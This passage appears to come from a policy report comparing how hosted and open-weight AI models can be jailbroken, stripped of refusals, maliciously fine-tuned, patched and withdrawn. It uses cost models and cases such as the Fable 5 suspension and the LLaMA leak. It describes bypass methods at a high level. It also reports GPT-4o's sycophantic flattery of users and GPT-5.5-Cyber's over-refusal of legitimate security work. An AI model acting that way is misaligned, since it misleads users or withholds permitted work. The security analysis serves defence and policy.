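| Loss of model quality | From almost nothing to more than half of a test score | Small, if whoever alters the model takes care | No. Every user gets the weaker model |
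| Running the model | Usage fees | Hardware and electricity, or rent | Partly, if several people use one machine |
| Replacing banned accounts | New accounts after each ban | None on their own computer | Partly, through resellers |
| Risk of being identified | Payment details, internet addresses and logged conversations | Low on their own computer, higher on a rented one | No |
| Repeating the work after a patch | A new search each time the developer closes the bypass | None | Yes |

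### A simple model

For a hosted model, the average cost of one session in which the safeguards fail is

cost per session = *D* / *S* + *A*,

where *D* is the cost of discovering a bypass, *S* is the number of sessions attackers get from it before the developer repairs the safeguard, and *A* is the cost of accounts and usage fees for one session. For open weights, it is

cost per session = *R* / *N* + *H*,

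where *R* is the cost of removing the refusals, *N* is the number of people who download the altered model, and *H* is the cost of running it for one session. This treats each download as a single session, so it overstates the cost for anyone who uses a copy more than once.

Neither formula includes lost quality or the risk of arrest. A rough correction for lost quality is easy to add. If a jailbroken model completes only half as many tasks, the attacker needs about twice as many sessions. The risk of arrest has no obvious price, though it may deter some people more than all the other costs combined.

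Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, so *D* is $700. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed about seven hours on the better-defended system in its 2025 comparison. The other numbers are assumptions. Accounts and fees cost $5 a session, and the attacker runs ten sessions a day. The last column of the table shows the total for an attacker who needs 100 sessions and has to pay for a new search after each patch.

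| Repair time | Sessions before repair | Cost per session if the attacker uses them all | Total for a 100-session project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | $75.00 | $7,500 |
| 1 week | 70 | $15.00 | $1,900 |
| 30 days | 300 | $7.33 | $1,200 |
| 1 year | 3,650 | $5.19 | $1,200 |

The project takes ten days, so a patch that arrives later does not affect it. Cutting the repair time from a year to 30 days does not raise this attacker's costs. Cutting it from 30 days to a week adds $700, and from a week to a day adds another $5,600.

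Patching is therefore most effective against attackers who need many sessions. An attacker who needs only one session pays $705 however quickly the developer patches. Patching also helps little when the safeguards are easy to beat. If the search takes ten minutes instead of seven hours, *D* falls to about $17, and a session costs less than $7 even with daily repairs.

These totals assume that each new search costs as much as the first, which probably overstates the attacker's costs. An attacker can sometimes rewrite an old jailbreak instead of starting again, as Timm and colleagues did. If each later search took one hour, the project would cost $2,100 with one-day repairs instead of $7,500. The developer would then gain more from a patch that stops the whole family of attacks than from releasing narrow patches faster.

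#### Secret and shared bypasses

A developer that can retrain its filters in a day may still leave a bypass open for a year if it doesn't notice it. By then, the cost of discovering the bypass in the example has fallen to 19 cents a session. Beyond that, the attacker only has to pay for accounts and risk being caught by monitoring in some other way.

An attacker on a hosted model has to choose between keeping a bypass secret so that it lasts and publishing it so that many people can use it. An attacker who keeps it secret pays for the whole search alone. If the attacker publishes it and 1,000 people each run ten sessions before the developer patches it the next day, the discovery cost is 7 cents a session. A quick patch limits this cheap misuse to a day rather than a month.

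Nobody has to make this choice with open weights, because an altered copy keeps working no matter how many people know about it. If removing the refusals takes an hour of someone's time, worth $100, and 1,000 people download the result and run one session each at $2, the cost per session is $2.10. Someone who removed the refusals and didn't share the result would pay $300 for 100 sessions, a quarter of the cheapest total in the table.

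### Attack times by type of access

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended hosted one, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. FAR.AI's summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise. Davies did not give that number in the talk, but it matches the two times on the institute's chart, which labels the difference only as "+10x".

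The institute notes that attack times for open-weight models are similar to those for hosted systems and subjects with weaker protection, which took its experts 10 to 30 minutes. Keeping a model on its own servers lets a developer defend it well, but the developer still has to build strong safeguards.

The chart compares single examples of unnamed models, so the ratio of 15 could easily differ for another pair. It also covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak. At $100 an hour, the two searches would cost about $33 and $500, a difference that many attackers could afford to ignore. The difference becomes larger if the developer of the hosted model later patches the jailbreak and the attacker has to pay for another search.

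A hosted service can also leave a known jailbreak unfixed. DeepSeek publishes the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and also offers the model through its own API. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked it through the API. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2. It worked on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

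DeepSeek could have blocked that public jailbreak on its own servers but evidently had not. An attacker who had seen the post needed almost no effort to find a jailbreak.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures discovery in dollars, which cannot be compared directly with the institute's hours. The dollar figures cover API credits, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains, while the institute's times cover expert labour and exclude computing. An attacker interested in only one subject may pay less than the overall figure. For Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for cyber misuse alone and $58 overall.

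### The speed and spread of refusal removal

Removing a model's refusals can take even less time than finding a jailbreak. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a tool that anyone can download to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than 10 minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's article, which The Irish Times republished. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The 10 minutes don't include the time spent writing the tool, but its users don't have to repeat that work.

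The tool's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google did not dispute this. It called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it tests its open models rigorously before launch. If he is right, Gemma 4's refusals withstood the technique for less time than a developer of a hosted model usually needs to patch a filter.

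The creator also said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads each. If each removal took $100 worth of someone's time, it would cost less than 3 cents per download. The model and download counts are his own, and a few popular models probably account for most of the downloads. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system may download the same file many times. Even if there were only one user for every hundred downloads, removal would cost less than $3 per user.

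The people who remove safeguards often have no plans to harm anyone. The tool's creator told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that he objects to a small group of companies deciding what is acceptable. Others want unrestricted models for security research or for generating pornography. Criminals can use what these people publish without doing any of the work themselves. On one cybercrime forum, someone recommended the same tool to a user who wanted AI help with scam calls, according to Alice, an AI security company.

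Removing safeguards from a large model can cost more, though still not very much. Researchers from several institutions evaluated the safety of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 when it was one of the leading open-weight models. *Kimi K2.5*, a news summary of their work, reports that one red-teamer cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, while preserving its core abilities, with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. At $100 an hour for labour, the total would be about $1,500, or $1.50 per user if 1,000 people used the modified model.

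The UK and US government institutes that tested Kimi K3, a later model from the same company, found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *R* was zero for those tasks because there was nothing to remove.

Removal should cost much more when the developer has thoroughly filtered dangerous material out of the training data, though nobody has published a reliable figure. In principle, a removal that cost $100,000 would still come to only $100 each for 1,000 users. But volunteers who will spend ten hours on a model are unlikely to spend $100,000 and then give the result away, and a criminal group that paid that much might prefer to keep the model to itself. A safeguard that is expensive to remove can therefore protect the public both by raising *R* and by making people less likely to share the altered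 copy.

### Ability retained after a jailbreak

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may end up with a less capable model. Some jailbreaks require the model to follow odd instructions or interpret a disguised question, which can make it worse at the task itself. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the loss of accuracy under 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. They tested each model with and without a jailbreak on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. They report the loss as a share of the original score, so a fall from 60% to 40% is a loss of one third.

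Jailbreaks lowered the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, by 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed the most thinking before answering. In that setting, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Stronger models seem to cope better with jailbreaks, so as models improve, developers can rely less on jailbreaks to reduce performance.

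The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on a test that requires a lot of reasoning, but by only 12.0% on one that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. At that rate, an attacker who had to repeat the failed work would need roughly two thirds more sessions.

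An average over many jailbreaks probably overstates how much model ability a skilled attacker loses, because the attacker can choose the best jailbreak. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Among those that often did, some reduced the model's ability by about a third, but the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's by only 2%. The versions of this attack that best evaded the classifier reduced ability no more than the others. Similarly, OpenAI's best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed the model's score on cybersecurity tasks.

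Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less useful. Their evidence is good for factual questions but weaker for long projects. They tested only Claude models and assumed that jailbreaks reduce performance on harmful biology questions about as much as on harmless ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, so the results better represent a patient attacker than a hurried one.

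Carefully removing a model's refusals also appears to reduce its accuracy only slightly. Llama and Qwen models kept almost all their accuracy on dangerous subjects afterward, so in most cases neither kind of attacker can expect to lose much accuracy.

### Hardware and rented servers

Running the model is the only cost that can be higher for someone with the weights than for someone using a hosted model. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now run the removal tool. That may be true for small models, but a cheap laptop can't hold the largest ones.

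Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. In the compact format of its official release, each weight takes about half a byte, so the model needs roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory. That would fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each, and the conversation would need more memory on top of that. Few individuals could buy such a machine, and if a criminal group bought one, it would sit idle most of the time.

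Renting removes most of the hardware barrier. Several companies run open-weight models on their own servers and charge for use, which spreads the cost of the chips over many customers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on one such service, which ran the official weights with no filter, and on a service with Moonshot AI's own filter. Customers of the unfiltered service need no hardware of their own and face only the safeguards that Moonshot AI built into the weights.

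Open-weight models can be cheap to run. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that running a complete cybersecurity benchmark cost $32 with Kimi K3 and 51 cents with the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. GLM-5.3-flash, another open-weight model, scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 for about $2. Attackers often don't need the largest model, and a smaller one can be much cheaper without being much worse. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models could match the cyber performance of slightly older hosted models at a fraction of the cost.

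These prices are for models as their developers released them. Someone who wants a very large model without refusals has to find a company that offers an altered copy, or rent chips and load one. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 18 chips would cost $54 an hour. In the earlier example, a session with a jailbroken hosted model cost $15 when the developer took a week to repair its safeguards, and $75 when it took a day. For the very largest models, a hosted jailbreak may therefore be cheaper unless the developer patches quickly.

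Renting also brings back some of the attacker's risk of being identified. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers, while one that only rents out chips knows who paid for them but may not see what the customer's model writes. An attacker can also choose among many such companies in different countries, and needs only one that does not check its customers closely.

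## Arrangements between hosting and release

A cloud company that serves an open-weight model can filter requests and ban customers, even though it did not train the model and cannot stop anyone from downloading it elsewhere. In several other common arrangements, too, a company has only some of the powers that come with running its own model on its own servers. (A closed model, in the table, is one whose developer does not publish the weights.)

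| Arrangement | Who can see use | Who can patch | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | The provider | The provider, though each customer's version has its own weights | The provider |
| Open-weight model on a cloud service | The cloud company, for its own customers | The cloud company can change its filters. Downloaded copies stay as they are. | The cloud company can stop serving the model. Nobody can recall the weights. |
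| Closed model on a partner's cloud | The partner. The developer may see nothing. | The developer and the partner together | Either of them, on that cloud |
| Closed model on a customer's machines | The customer | The developer, if the customer installs the update | The developer, if the customer complies |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | The developer, though sometimes only as far as a partner company | The developer | The developer, one user at a time if necessary |

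### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets customers train a hosted model on their own examples without receiving the weights. Under OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, customers supply at least ten example conversations. OpenAI runs the training and gives the customer a private version of the model to use through the API. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, points out that this arrangement makes the provider fully responsible for the model's safety.

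Customers can use these services to weaken a model's safeguards. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) describes an early test in which researchers used ten openly harmful examples and 20 cents in OpenAI fees to override many of the safeguards in two models. They also succeeded with 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag. In 2024, other researchers found ways to include harmful material that content filters could not recognise.

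The damage can also be accidental. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognise harmful requests but become more compliant in general. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) also found changes in the opinions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on small datasets that passed moderation. One dataset contained 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy about food supplements, with research to support every claim. After this training, the model's score for challenging dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

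Another dataset contained 200 right-leaning answers about economics. After training on this dataset, the model expressed extreme views in 28% of its answers to open questions about social groups, compared with none of the original model's answers. Across the study, accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a customer who checked only that the model still worked would not have noticed the change.

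#### Checks before and after training

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks that its Azure cloud service runs when a customer fine-tunes a model. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and rejects the fine-tuning job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. But the listed categories don't specifically include weapons or computer crime, so a model that had become more willing to explain toxin production might pass.

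A more thorough check can compare the model before and after training. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight known attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, all of which got past the existing defences. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor that could read the training data, question both versions of the model, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, adapting the requests to anything suspicious it found in the data. The auditor gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

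The auditor caught the attack in 56.2% of audits of malicious jobs, with the alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless jobs. The detection rate was 23.1% when the auditor could only read the data, and 19.4% when it could only run the standard requests.

The 1% false-alarm rate is a very rough estimate because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with the same tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, although a smaller set of tools still caught 45.3% of attacks. Honest customers would also greatly outnumber attackers on a real service. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with the 56.2% and 1% rates would raise about 18 false alarms for every attack it caught. Some of those alarms would still be useful, because the auditor sometimes flagged jobs that had unintentionally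 weakened the model.

#### Defences during training, and repairs afterwards

The provider also controls the training run. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes that the provider combine each customer's data with safety training, without trying to identify harmful examples. The method is meant to work even when all of the customer's examples are harmful. Someone fine-tuning downloaded weights could leave out the safety training, so this kind of defence suits a hosted service much better than an open release.

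The provider can also apply tamper-resistant training, such as Booster, before users fine-tune the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods protect less well as the share of harmful data rises. A provider could therefore reject datasets that are mostly harmful and use these methods against the smaller amounts of harmful data that its checks miss.

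Repairing a customised model is difficult. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains that the provider may not know which examples caused the damage, how they changed the model, or whether the customer will train it again. Retraining the original model would not by itself repair the customised versions, since each has its own weights. The provider can still put classifiers around a damaged version or delete it. It would need to check a linear probe before relying on it, because fine-tuning may have changed the activations the probe reads.

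A provider can also close the service. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, links the decision to newer models needing less customisation. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, including any with weakened safeguards that nobody has noticed.

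### Open-weight models on cloud services

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish managed hosting, in which another organisation runs the model, from self-hosting, in which users run it on their own or rented machines. A managed host can see requests and add safeguards that the developer did not supply.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own service, and so can any other company that hosts the model. One option is Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could presumably respond to some new kinds of misuse by rewriting the rules,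 without retraining anything.

Such a repair protects only against misuse by that host's customers. Every other host has to make its own repair, and an attacker can look for a host that hasn't, such as the service that ran Kimi K3 without a filter.

Filters on hosted copies can also mislead safety testers. Solaiman and colleagues note that an interface can hide the filters around a model and mislead users about how the model performs. When a hosted copy refuses a request, the refusal may come from the host's filter, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the downloaded weights would refuse too.

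A host can stop serving a model at any time. The developer may be able to require the host to stop if the licence allows, but licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. A large cloud company probably has more reason to obey a licence than an anonymous downloader, because the developer can identify the company and sue it.

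### Closed models on other companies' machines

Developers of closed models often sell access both directly and through a large cloud company. Microsoft says its Azure AI services run entirely on its own servers, with no connection to the models' developers while the models are in use. It does not share customers' logs or content with those developers.

When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, a hospital can use them without sharing its records with OpenAI. However, OpenAI cannot search conversations on Azure for signs of misuse, so any monitoring there falls to Microsoft. Someone OpenAI bans could try again as an Azure customer, and Microsoft might not recognise them unless the two companies share information about bans.

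Repairs may also take longer without a live connection, because the developer presumably has to hand over a new version of the model and wait for the partner to install it. The partner may have its own filters. Azure's default filters check both prompts and answers, but Microsoft lets customers configure them, so two customers using the same model may have different protection.

A defence ministry might want to run a closed model on its own machines for secret work. The developer would have less control over that copy than over a model it hosted itself. If the machines had no outside connection, the developer would receive no logs and would depend on the customer to install each patch. But unlike a publisher of open weights, it would know who had the copy and could require updates in the contract.

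#### Old versions kept for compatibility

Developers also limit their own repairs by keeping old versions in service. A business may have built and tested its software around one version of a model, and a sudden change to the model could break that software. OpenAI therefore offers dated versions. It plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027. The refusal behavior of such a version presumably stays the same while it is available, much as it would in a downloaded copy, but OpenAI can still change the filters around it.

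OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI makes an exception to these notice periods when safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

Misusers can take advantage of having several models to choose from, as the bird flu researcher did with Claude. Old models are usually less capable, which limits the harm they can do, but a developer that patches only its newest model leaves attackers an easier target.

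### Different safeguards for different users

A developer that runs its own model can also relax the safeguards for people it has checked. Anthropic has offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards for different users. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, announced in May 2026, does something similar for computer security. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* describes three levels at launch: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with a form of access reserved for verified defenders, and a restricted model called GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

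In August, OpenAI added two tiers for partners (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol that can look for unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for the share of a set of security requests that each option answered. Sol answered 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify these figures. The set probably consisted of especially risky requests, because Daybreak Blue would be of little use if it refused 98% of ordinary defensive work.

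Vetting lets a developer block a risky request from a stranger and answer the same request from a security company, but it does not guarantee that the company's employees will behave well or keep their passwords safe. Some Daybreak partners build OpenAI's models into their own products, and OpenAI may then see only the partner's account. The number of users to check is likely to grow. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services. If one of them misuses the model, OpenAI can end that user's access without affecting the rest.

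#### Widening access in stages

A developer can start with a few vetted users and admit more as it learns how they use the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 named partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and later to about 40 more operators of critical infrastructure. Early users can also fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. IDM reports that Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found during an evaluation of Mythos Preview.

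A developer can use a restricted release to learn how to adjust its safeguards. After security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse less, and the share of requests answered in OpenAI's test rose from 57.3% to 95.0%. But vetted defenders are less likely to reveal how criminals would misuse a model, so the developer may learn that only as it admits people it knows less about. It can then tighten the filters or return to a smaller group.

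Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also propose a tiered approach to open-weight models, which allows greater openness only after a developer has demonstrated safety. A developer could host a model first, then share the weights with a few laboratories, and publish them only if nothing worrying turned up. It could stop at any point before publication, but once it had shared the weights, it would depend on every laboratory to keep them secret. After publication, it could no longer restrict access to a smaller group or see what new users were doing.

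A hosted trial would show how people use the model with its safeguards in place, but not what they could do after removing its refusals. The developer would have to test that separately before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

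## Withdrawing a hosted model and trying to recall released weights

A developer that hosts its model can end everyone's access to it, temporarily or permanently. Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch and within five hours of receiving a government order. Companies that have tried to recall weights from the public have had much less success, even when they acted sooner after release.

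### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls Fable 5's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied to a model and says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

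On Thursday evening, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration to report a way around those safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick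 did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not to Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

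The software developer Simon Willison timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) shows that the model was still answering at 9:57 pm Eastern and was unavailable by 9:59. His script then received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older model. The cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter. Anthropic spent part of that time talking to the government, so switching the model off may have taken much less time.

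### What the bypass gave an attacker

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies heavily on administration sources, reports that the bypass gave Fable 5 users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If that is right, the public briefly had access to abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release widely.

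Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and exposed none of those abilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

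Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and because of it a safeguard can fail without releasing anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says that Amazon's technique got an answer from inside the margin, and that its classifiers should have blocked the answer but it was of little use to an attacker.

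Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought it was wrong even to call it a bypass. Anthropic had shown her the research report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers asked for ordinary bug fixes. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. People who defend computer systems do this kind of work every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defence.

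Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026). CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris said they had not read the research.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what this technique produced. The company named the models that could do the same work, and an outsider who had read the report agreed that the work was routine. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and chose the outsider. The government may also have had unpublished evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

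Officials also complained about how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. The officials' complaint makes sense only for a hosted model, since a publisher of weights could not have paused access.

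Anthropic objected to the standard as well. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argues that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model whenever one is found would essentially halt new releases. An official partly answered this objection, telling Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. But the administration had not said publicly how severe a jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. Anthropic and its partners began drafting their four-part severity scale partly to settle such questions.

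### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and sent engineers to Washington to go through the changes with the government. A US official told Axios that Anthropic made further changes because the first ones did not satisfy the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic does not mention this rejection in its own account. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

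Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The government could approve these users by name, which it could not do for the general public using Fable 5.

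The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 18 days after the cut-off. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited longer. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported.

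Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic does not give a blocking rate for variants of the technique, and variants were harder to stop in the *Rapid Response* experiments. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that most organisations that need the stronger model for defence will never qualify for Mythos 5.

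If Amazon's researchers were the first to use the technique, and did so after the launch, the repair took between 20 and 22 days. (It may have been finished before 1 July, since Anthropic also had to wait for agency heads to approve it.) But the public could have used the bypass for at most three and a half days, because Anthropic switched the model off while it worked on the patch. Withdrawal therefore gives a developer time for a slow repair without leaving the weakness open, but it also takes the model away from every honest user.

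Anthropic could also check its records for other uses of the technique, because it had required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It did not say in its announcement whether it had found any.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed a change to a hosted model in April 2025 without any government order. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

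OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update, watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday could see the problem clearly.

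OpenAI made a partial repair late on Sunday by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Most users had the faulty model for about four days, roughly half of which passed before OpenAI was sure something was wrong.

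A rollback is quicker than a repair if the earlier version does not have the fault. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o before it understood what had gone wrong with the new one. Fable 5 had no earlier version to restore, so its users had to use Opus 4.8, a less capable model. OpenAI's rollback took longer than Anthropic's cut-off, probably because a service has to keep working while its developer replaces the model.

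### The LLaMA leak

Meta quickly lost control of the weights of its first LLaMA models. On 24 February 2023, it invited researchers at universities, government agencies and other organisations to apply for access under a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the web forum 4chan. Users soon put the models on sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

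Meta (2023) sent one of these requests to GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 20 March. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders: an original and its copies. Meta had complained about material that helped people download the models as well as about hosting them, so some of the repositories may not have contained weights. GitHub could deal with the whole network at once because it ran the site and could identify the copies.

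Meta could do nothing about the original leak. The link on 4chan used BitTorrent, which lets people pass files directly to one another. No central company stores the file, so Meta would have had to find and stop each person who was sharing it. It also could not know how many people had saved a copy without sharing it.

Before the leak, a recall might have worked. Meta had approved the recipients and could have asked them to delete their copies, though it would have had to trust them to comply. Vice wrote at the time that the leak had bypassed the protections Meta's application process was supposed to provide.

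### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

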